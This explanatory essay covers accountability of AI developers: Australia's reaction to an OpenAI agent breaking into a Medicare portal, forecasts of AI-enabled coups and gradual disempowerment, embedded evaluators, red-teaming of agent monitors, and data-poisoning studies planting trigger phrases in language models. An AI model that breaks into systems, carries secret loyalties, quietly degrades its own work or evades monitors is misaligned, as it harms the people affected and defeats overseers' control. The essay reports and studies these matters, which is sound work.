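The consequences for OpenAI were slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that nobody expects OpenAI to face a penalty. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

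OpenAI did change how it behaves. Kwon said the company now warns those affected before it fully understands what happened, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days, but OpenAI could return to its old practice without breaking any Australian law.

The government wants to close that gap. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and companies would have to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The hearing does not fully explain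 these plans, because the government had already announced plans for national AI standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*.

Some of this may never happen. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the recommendation is only that the government "consider" making reporting compulsory. The government has also kept the full review secret, so voters cannot easily judge how well its agencies performed.

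A duty to report works only if reporting a breach costs a company less than hiding it. Suppose the penalty for hiding a breach is $100 million and the chance of being caught is 10%. Hiding it then costs $10 million on average, so a company that expects to lose more than that by reporting will be tempted to hide it. This is a good reason to be lenient with companies that report promptly, and Head Topics says Australia is likely to do so.

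### The reach of national law

Australia's ministers say the new rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). A government can exclude a foreign company from its market, but it usually has little power over what the company does at home. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of an experiment in the United States, not a product on sale in Australia, so banning ChatGPT in Australia would not have prevented the break-in.

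The threat of exclusion can still influence a company that wants to keep its Australian customers. The threat is more powerful coming from the European Union, where the company would lose far more customers. Carrying it out would also hurt the country that made it, because its businesses and hospitals would have to do without the excluded models. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said AI was not a technology the country could run away from.

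In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who observes that large companies move easily between countries while law enforcement is divided by country. Veitch thinks the problem goes deeper because autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether, since an AI agent is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not deter it.

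Veitch is right that prosecuting the agent would be pointless, but the law often makes someone responsible for things that cannot be punished themselves, such as dogs and chemical plants. Australia's proposed offence would likewise make the developer responsible for what its model does. It would still be hard to prove what counted as reasonable steps, and to enforce a judgement against a company whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

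California does not have this difficulty with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because all four are headquartered there. Its laws may protect Australians better than some Australian laws could, although Australians cannot vote there. Grant and Keohane would recognise the problem that the people who can impose consequences are not the people who may suffer harm.

### Why companies support laws that restrain them

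OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches, and both had supported New York's safety law. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the officials meant to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one, and supporting a mild bill may prevent a stricter one. The small fines in New York and California fit this explanation.

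The other explanation is that some of these rules are sensible and the companies know it. A developer that reports its accidents while its rivals hide theirs will look more dangerous than they do. A law that makes everyone report removes that disadvantage, so a company may sincerely want the law even if it would not report alone. The American state laws also put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which counts against the idea that the large companies wanted these laws to burden small competitors.

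The industry is also too divided for either explanation to apply to all of it. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against one of the law's authors. Brockman may have been acting for himself, but the company could benefit from both positions.

Companies' support for a law is most informative about their sincerity when the law would burden them. The reporting rule would do so to some extent, because it would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Medicare breach sooner. A leading developer would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it asked for fines as large as Europe's in its home state, or for a regulator that could delay its next model.

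## Would more capable AI weaken the checks that members and customers have?

The groups that have won concessions from AI developers had something the companies needed. OpenAI's board gave way to its staff in 2023 because it could not run the company without them. Several writers argue that leaders with more capable AI would need other people less, and that members, customers and voters would therefore lose influence.

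### Power that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because institutions depend on their work. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, even if they never protest. A dictator can ignore elections but still needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

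Drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped their factories. If robots ran the factories and AI helped to suppress dissent, elites would have less to fear. Other scholars think elites extended the vote because they were competing with one another. If so, democracy may depend less on workers' usefulness, since rival politicians would still want votes.

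In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxing their people's work. These governments gain little from educating their citizens, and many have left most of their people poor. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to behave similarly. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and its oil may run out.

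Rentier states differ greatly, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think policy in such countries depends on how rulers judge the threats to their power. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one.

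So rulers who don't need people's taxes may still look after them. But Omanis got better public services without any power to dismiss the sultan, whereas Norwegians can vote out a government that neglects them. Norway is the more relevant example for most countries where AI developers are based, because those countries already have competing parties and independent courts. Its example is less reassuring about what would happen if AI replaced soldiers and civil servants, because Norway still employs people in those jobs.

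### Seizure or slow loss

These writers disagree about whether anyone has to intend the result. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, considers leaders who deliberately use AI to take power. A coup today needs many people to help or at least stand aside. AI systems could replace those people if the systems obeyed one leader instead of the law, or had secret loyalties that testers failed to find. A few people might also gain sole access to systems that were exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

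In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article for people choosing a career, Hadshar points out that large projects have always needed large workforces, so their leaders had to persuade people that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with an AI workforce could go ahead without persuading workers. Hadshar acknowledges, though, that mature democracies almost never have coups.

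Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a coup. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that moves faster by letting AI decide, and a government may automate its army because a rival has. Each choice seems reasonable at the time but leaves people with a little less influence. Kulveit and colleagues think power might eventually pass to AI systems themselves, whereas Drago and Laine mostly expect the owners of AI to keep it.

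Hadshar takes both routes seriously. In a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described how the United States might keep holding elections that have lost most of their effect. In her scenario, political parties rely on AI systems made by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A small group then decides foreign policy and investment, and most people go along with it because they are getting richer.

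Another disagreement is over who would gain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of government and military officials as well as company executives. Carvalho expects the leading American companies to merge with the security services, because the government will want to protect their models from theft and keep them ahead of China's. Hadshar told Qureshi that stricter government oversight of developers might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

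The deterrence condition assumes a leader who weighs a gain against the risk of punishment, so it fits deliberate seizure much better than slow loss. If a thousand firms each replace their staff to keep up with the others, there may be no misconduct to punish. Responsibility would then be spread across a whole economy, which is a larger version of Bovens' problem of many hands.

### What AI could do to deterrence

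For a leader who does weigh up whether to commit misconduct, more capable AI could change the chance of a sanction (p), the loss from the sanction (L) and the gain from the misconduct (G). The table shows which of these, or which link in p, each development would affect.

| What AI might do | What changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Replace employees | Fewer people learn of misconduct, and the leader suffers less | The company has fewer witnesses, and a walkout stops less work |
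| Stay inside the company or go to a few buyers | Fewer people learn of misconduct or can act on it | Customers cannot judge or give up a product they have never had |
| Become the main source of advice | Fewer people learn of misconduct | The developer can influence what its critics hear |
| Persuade better than people can | Fewer people act | Leaders can win over critics or discourage them |
| Earn money without workers or consumers | L falls | A strike or boycott costs the leader less |
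| Make it easier to take lasting power | G rises | The leader has more to gain from misconduct |

Small reductions in each chance can greatly reduce p, because the chances are multiplied together. Suppose a developer's staff have a 0.8 chance of learning of some misconduct, a 0.5 chance of acting on it if they do, and a 0.5 chance of making the leader suffer if they act. Then p, the chance that the leader suffers for the misconduct, is 0.2, and the loss has to exceed five times the gain to deter the leader. If AI halved each chance, p would fall to 0.025, and the loss would have to exceed 40 times the gain. If AI also made the gain ten times as large, the loss would have to exceed 400 times the original gain.

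### If employees become replaceable

Anthropic has published the most direct figure on how far AI has taken over the work of AI developers. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on work done in August, compared with under 1% in February. That is a large rise in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Nor could Anthropic necessarily manage without 26% of its researchers, since someone has to decide what to investigate and check the results.

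Other evidence suggests much of this work still needs people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

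Partial automation could even give the remaining staff more leverage. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 researchers, and AI takes over the work of 900. If the other 100 do things AI can't, 50 of them could stop half of the research by leaving, which would previously have taken 500. Fifty people can also organise more easily than 500. But the developer could keep people who agreed with its leaders, and could pay each of the 100 ten times as much without raising its wage bill.

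This leverage would disappear if AI could do the last tenth as well. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it may miss that target.

Employees can also refuse to do things they think are wrong. Thousands of Google's staff objected to Project Maven without needing anyone's permission. An AI system that took over their work might object too, but only if its developer had trained it to or had failed to train it not to. Leaders who aren't sure what their AI will do may hesitate to rely on it, and Hadshar, in an article for 80,000 Hours, lists this as one reason power may stay widely distributed.

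### If customers cannot use the best models

The public already lacks access to some of the most capable AI systems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. It has also restricted the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Such restrictions are sensible if a model could help criminals break into computers.

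But restricting access to a model also means fewer people can notice its faults. If OpenAI had used the harmful GPT-4o update of April 2025 only internally, ChatGPT's users could not have complained about it. Australians likewise could not object to the internal agent that broke into their Medicare portal until OpenAI reported the break-in.

Customers who object to an internal model can still cancel the products they buy from the company. This works as long as the company needs their money. Suppose a developer's only revenue is $100 billion a year from customers. If customers who provide $20 billion of that leave in protest, the company loses 20% of its revenue. If it also earned $900 billion a year from businesses that its own AI ran, the same boycott would cost it 2%. No developer is close to this yet, and all of them still depend on sales or investors.

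Kulveit and colleagues expect consumers to lose influence over the whole economy, not only over AI developers. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying people for their work. If AI did most of that work, people would have much less to spend unless governments redistributed the proceeds. Even with redistribution, consumers could become richer and still lose influence. Someone whose income doubles while the economy grows tenfold can buy twice as much, but her share of total spending falls by 80%, so firms have less reason to care what she wants.

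Redistribution would also make people dependent on the state. The state would gain what Kulveit and colleagues call "economic leverage over humans" at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

Carvalho describes a kind of reverse boycott, in which the AI company refuses to sell. A firm that has replaced its staff with AI cannot easily do without its supplier, so the supplier can raise its prices until it takes much of the firm's profit. The supplier might also cut off a firm or country it disliked. If it quietly made its AI perform worse, the victim could find this hard to prove.

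### If leaders know more and argue better

Michels described a gap in knowledge between leaders and everyone else, and Hadshar expects it to widen if AI speeds up research. Outsiders would need AI advisers to keep up with events, and those advisers might come from the companies the outsiders were trying to judge. An adviser could favour its developer even if nobody intended it to. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar was more concerned about how journalists and the Supreme Court would get their information than about how the general public would.

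Qureshi doubted that people would trust what a company's AI told them about powerful people. Hadshar replied that people believe much of what they read online, having learned which sources to trust, and might treat AI the same way. She thought that AI whose advice was usually good but slightly slanted would do more harm than extremely unreliable AI, which people might stop using altogether.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the AI influenced people's behaviour as well as their survey answers.

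This doesn't mean that a developer could talk the public out of regulating it, because voters, unlike people who have agreed to take part in an experiment, can ignore a company they distrust. Critics can use persuasive AI too, although they would be at a disadvantage if the developer kept its most persuasive model for itself. Legislators may be an easier target than voters because there are so few of them. Hadshar's article describes hypothetical AI-run lobbying campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and help with re-election.

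### Rivals and open models

Competition gives people some protection against all of this. Customers and staff who dislike one developer can go to another, and a developer that holds back its best model may lose sales to one that doesn't. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP. Most of today's powerful people would lose out if one small group took control, so they have reason to prevent it.

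Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for any company to keep AI to itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on a capability index run by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. The gap is substantial, but the scores don't show how many months it will take to close.

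Carvalho considers what would happen if anyone could build or run very capable AI cheaply, which he thought became more likely after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. AI companies could then no longer threaten to cut anyone off, and every country could have its own systems. But he thinks power might still concentrate among the companies that build services on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than suppliers of network equipment such as Cisco did. Governments might also restrict open models to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and hostile states.

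A three-month lag matters more the faster AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead has systems that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its followers' systems can. If automated research reduced the doubling time to one month, the leader's systems could complete tasks eight times as long. Followers also need chips to run their models, and a company with a million chips can do far more with the same model than a union with ten.

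Competition also pushes companies to replace people with AI, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. A developer with strong rivals cannot easily keep staff in jobs that AI does better, or put staff concerns ahead of speed. Competition therefore protects customers from one badly run company better than it protects people in general from becoming unnecessary.

### What leaders would still need

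However capable their AI became, developers would still need chips, electricity, land and money, so the people who control these resources would have some power over developers. Voters can refuse permission for a data centre, and investors can refuse to pay for it. But chipmakers and cloud companies have much more of this power than the public does, and they usually want developers to buy more. Developers would therefore be answering to the wrong people, which is Keohane's problem again.

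Governments can also use force. They can seize computers or arrest executives, and a company with a few thousand employees and no army would struggle to resist. In 2026 the American government restricted whom Anthropic could serve and where the Pentagon's contractors could use its models. This considerable power over developers helps the public only while the public has some control over the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect that control to weaken as AI takes over work in the army, the police and the civil service.

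AI could also make members more powerful by reducing rational ignorance. A shareholder has less reason to stay uninformed if an AI assistant can read a long prospectus in a minute and point out what matters. An assistant could also find thousands of customers with the same complaint and draft a claim for each. Hadshar told Qureshi that majorities might become more powerful than ever if AI made it easier for them to coordinate.

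Such tools would help meet the deterrence condition by helping more people learn of misconduct and act on it. They would do less for the third link, because even a perfectly organised strike does little harm to an employer if AI can do the strikers' work. Leaders can also use the tools, for instance to identify the organisers.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. He thinks people who see their influence shrinking would probably organise against it, and the resulting conflict could change or reverse the trend.

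People who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or demand a ban long before it can. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

There is already some resistance, including the votes against data centres and the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. But Jedlička gives better reasons to expect resistance than to expect it to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and stop it, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to stop.

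The outcome may depend on when people act. A general strike does serious harm to employers who cannot replace the strikers, but the same strike ten years later might achieve almost nothing if AI could do most of their jobs by then. People who believe these forecasts therefore have a reason to use their leverage early, for example to win legal rights that they would keep even if they were no longer needed. If enough of them did so, the forecasts would be less likely to come true.

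### How much of this is forecast?

AI developers have automated some of their research and kept some models from the public, and researchers have measured how persuasive AI is. The large losses of influence are still predictions. No developer is known to have defeated a walkout by giving the strikers' work to AI, and no government has stopped answering to voters because AI provides its revenue. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its December 2025 level. Models have improved since then, but her argument is mainly about AI that can do most or all human work.

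Nobody knows when that will be possible. The 80,000 Hours article cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate every human occupation by 2116. The time it takes firms to adopt a new technology may explain some of the difference, but a gap of 69 years suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the survey worded the question. Carvalho calls his scenario a "tail risk", meaning a disastrous outcome that he thinks is unlikely but worth preparing for.

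Tax revenue may provide an early sign. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They expect this share to rise as AI companies earn more and workers earn less, moving towards the share that oil provides in Norway or even Saudi Arabia (75%). A government could also raise the share by increasing its corporate tax rate, so a rise would be stronger evidence if wages were also falling as a share of the economy.

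## Which changes would give members and customers more control?

Many proposals aim to give people more control over AI developers while the developers still need them. Some would help outsiders learn what a developer is doing. Others would make it easier to act together or to leave, and a few would give people a formal say over the leaders.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can test unreleased models, read internal documents and question staff, so they could recover some of the knowledge that customers lose when a developer keeps its best models to itself.

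In the past, outside evaluators often had limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed.

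Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI named four AI research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It takes METR's terms from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and Apollo's from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

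| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact a few kinds of information | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and must vouch for what staff say unless Apollo can confirm it independently |

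OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It had recently dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information with outside collaborators. All three say the company is retreating from Altman's pledge, and their dismissal may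 make other staff wary of talking to assessors.

Anthropic's evaluators have better terms, but readers still cannot see much of what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

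METR has done something to earn that trust. In May METR (2026) said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

The main objection is that developers choose who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both disputed that description. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and that those in the lowest need permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have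 a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic can also refuse access. Two days before Amodei's pledge, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test a new model before release.

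Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks also get far more examiners, and says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A law could stop developers from choosing their own examiners, though the Illinois audit law might not.

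Better staffing would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are often weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Evaluators cannot punish anyone, but they can give evidence to someone who can, as an audit office does for parliament. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company named its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Evidence from inside the company could be very important in such a case, so OpenAI has a reason to keep it confidential.

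### Pooling users' reports

Users find faults that expert evaluators didn't think to test for. Dai and colleagues propose collecting these discoveries through a permanent system they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern passed some threshold.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users and normally receives about 100 reports a week of dangerous advice about medicines. After an update, it gives bad advice to one user in 100,000, or 500 people, and a tenth of them report it, raising the weekly total to 150. Random variation would usually move the total by only about ten, so the administrator has good reason to investigate a pattern that no single user could have seen.

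Americans can already report suspected side effects of vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. In July 1999, health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and further research confirmed the danger. Reports about AI could be similarly useful. Dai and colleagues found that posts on a ChatGPT forum about therapy and companionship appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone counting the posts could have noticed this almost as it happened, long before OpenAI withdrew the model and users protested that they had lost a friend.

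But reports do not show how common a problem is, because some are false and nobody knows how many affected people stayed silent. An American doctor once tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report went into the database. A company's rivals or political opponents could submit thousands of false reports that sound more plausible.

Much also depends on who runs the reporting system. OpenAI could run one for ChatGPT and withdraw a faulty model quickly, but it could also ignore reports that would be expensive to act on. A nonprofit would be freer to publish reports but could not change the model. Dai and colleagues describe a third option, in which an organisation that buys an AI product collects reports from its own staff. For example, a hospital might learn that its note-taking software makes mistakes about medicines that patients take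 on a schedule. The supplier has more reason to act on the hospital's reports because the hospital could cancel its contract.

### Withholding or changing data

Customers also supply AI companies with data. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) describe three ways to use this as a threat. In a data strike, people stop providing data or delete what they have already provided. They can also supply misleading data, or give good data to a competitor.

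The third method may be the most effective. In simulations of systems such as film recommenders, Vincent and Hecht (2021) found that if 20% of a company's users gave their data to a small competitor, the competitor could sometimes get 80% of the way to the company's best performance. This is because each extra piece of data usually helps less than the one before.

Suppose every tenfold increase in data improves a system by one step. A company with a billion records is then three steps ahead of a rival with a million. If a fifth of the company's users copy their records to the rival, the rival gains 200 million records and 2.3 steps, which closes 77% of the gap. If the same users delete their records from the company, it loses about a tenth of a step. A data strike by a minority is therefore weak unless the strikers also give their data to a rival.

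Users of ChatGPT can join a data strike by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. They cannot easily remove what a finished model has already learned, and developers also train on websites, licensed material and data generated by other models. Companies can also resist a strike. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow agreed to supply OpenAI with programmers' answers from its site, some programmers deleted or defaced theirs in protest. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some protesters.

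Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied coordinated changes to data in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Imagine freelancers who want a job platform's software to credit them with a particular skill. They all add the same unusual symbol to their CVs and list the skill, so the software learns to connect the two. Let a be the share of the training data that the group controls, and u the share of other people's data that already contains the symbol. If the software learns its training data perfectly, the share of attempts in which the symbol works is

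**success ≥ 1 − u × (1 − a) / a**

If one CV in 10,000 already contains the symbol, a group with 1% of the data succeeds at least 99% of the time, and a group with 0.1% at least 90%. Hardt and his co-authors ran more than 2,000 trials on a language model trained on tens of thousands of CVs, and the results closely matched the theory.

In later studies, even smaller groups had an effect. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who added a song to carefully chosen places in their playlists. With less than 0.01% of the training data, the fans could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed as model size increased to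 13 billion parameters, though today's leading models are much larger.

These methods get round the collective action problem, because a tiny group is enough. But they give people control only over something narrow, such as how a model responds to one symbol or phrase. It is hard to see how that would make a developer pause training or turn down a military contract. A group could threaten more general sabotage, but such sabotage would harm other users and might break the law. Developers can also look for planted data and remove it.

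### Making it easier to leave

Other rules would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Data portability lets people take their records to another supplier, and interoperability lets people who use different suppliers deal with one another. Both have worked in telephone markets. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed carriers, and the large telephone companies cut their prices for toll-free calls.

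European law now requires some interoperability between messaging apps. Since late 2025, WhatsApp users in Europe have been able to exchange messages with people on two small rival apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. One of the 30 relatives who were waiting for each other to leave WhatsApp could now, in principle, switch without the others and stay in touch, but few people have heard of the alternatives.

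A law could require AI developers to accept instructions in a common format, which would let a firm switch suppliers without rewriting much of its software. This would probably help businesses more than individuals, who can already switch chatbots fairly easily.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Law and Policy Review*, points out that customers who change chatbots may still depend on the same suppliers of chips and computing power. It cites estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for the main chips used in AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the rental of computing power, and only one firm makes the machines needed to produce the smallest chips. Open models do not remove this dependence, because they still have to run on somebody's computers.

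The article therefore recommends rules for each layer of the industry. Governments could make cloud companies serve all developers on equal terms, or ban them from owning businesses in other layers. A ban would stop a company like Google from investing in Anthropic, renting it computers and competing with it at the same time. The article recommends rules like these over antitrust lawsuits, which can take years and deal with one abuse at a time.

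It also suggests public services and user-owned co-operatives. Swiss public universities showed that public alternatives are possible when they released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the best commercial models. Cost is the main obstacle to catching up. A co-operative with 100 million members would have to collect about $800 a year from each member to match the $807 billion that Anthropic may spend on computing power over ten years.

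A public body or co-operative could spend far less by renting out computers or adapting an open model. Many customers do not need the most capable AI, so they could switch to these services if they disliked the large developers' terms. But their departure would do little to restrain a developer that used its most dangerous models only internally, and the developer might lose its most demanding critics, as Nigeria's railways did.

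### Shares and seats on the board

Other proposals would let people vote on who leads an AI developer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) under a government's rules, and that people all over the world be able to buy shares in them. The rules would protect foreign shareholders' property and strengthen the companies' governance. Bostrom considers this imperfect but more inclusive and practical than a secret government project, especially if such AI arrives soon.

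People can already buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, but they don't gain much say over who leads those companies. Open investment would therefore increase members' control only if the new rules also limited founders' extra votes.

Even then, rich people would have most of the votes. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorer half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Wider ownership might still improve shareholders' incentives. If nearly everyone owned part of every AI developer, shareholders would have more reason to object, as the Meta shareholder did in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, when one developer profited at outsiders' expense.

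A law could instead reserve seats on the board for employees or users. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give employees half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. Smaller companies often have to give employees a third. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a 1994 reform that removed the one-third rule for new stock corporations. They found that the rule had not affected wages and that the companies covered by it had, if anything, invested more.

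This suggests that employee directors neither ruin companies nor change them very much. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when the company cheated on emissions tests. Employees of an AI developer who hold a lot of its stock may also share the other owners' financial interests. Still, a director can ask for documents and question the chief executive, which no customer or ordinary employee can do.

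An election for users' seats would probably have a low turnout, as Facebook's votes did, and the company could campaign for a friendly candidate. Without an organised opposition like the printers' second party, users might elect people who soon became part of the leadership.

### Citizens' assemblies

Governments can choose the members of a citizens' assembly at random instead of holding an election. Members spend weeks or months hearing evidence and discussing a question before they vote on it. Each has perhaps one vote in 100 instead of one in 100 million, which largely removes the reason for rational ignorance.

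Citizens' assemblies have handled difficult questions well. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

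British Columbia gave its citizens' assembly more power by promising in advance to hold a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed. In 2004, the Canadian province asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to recommend a voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported their proposal in 2005, just short of the 60% it needed. A legislature could similarly promise a public vote on an assembly's proposals for AI, or let an assembly veto the release of certain models.

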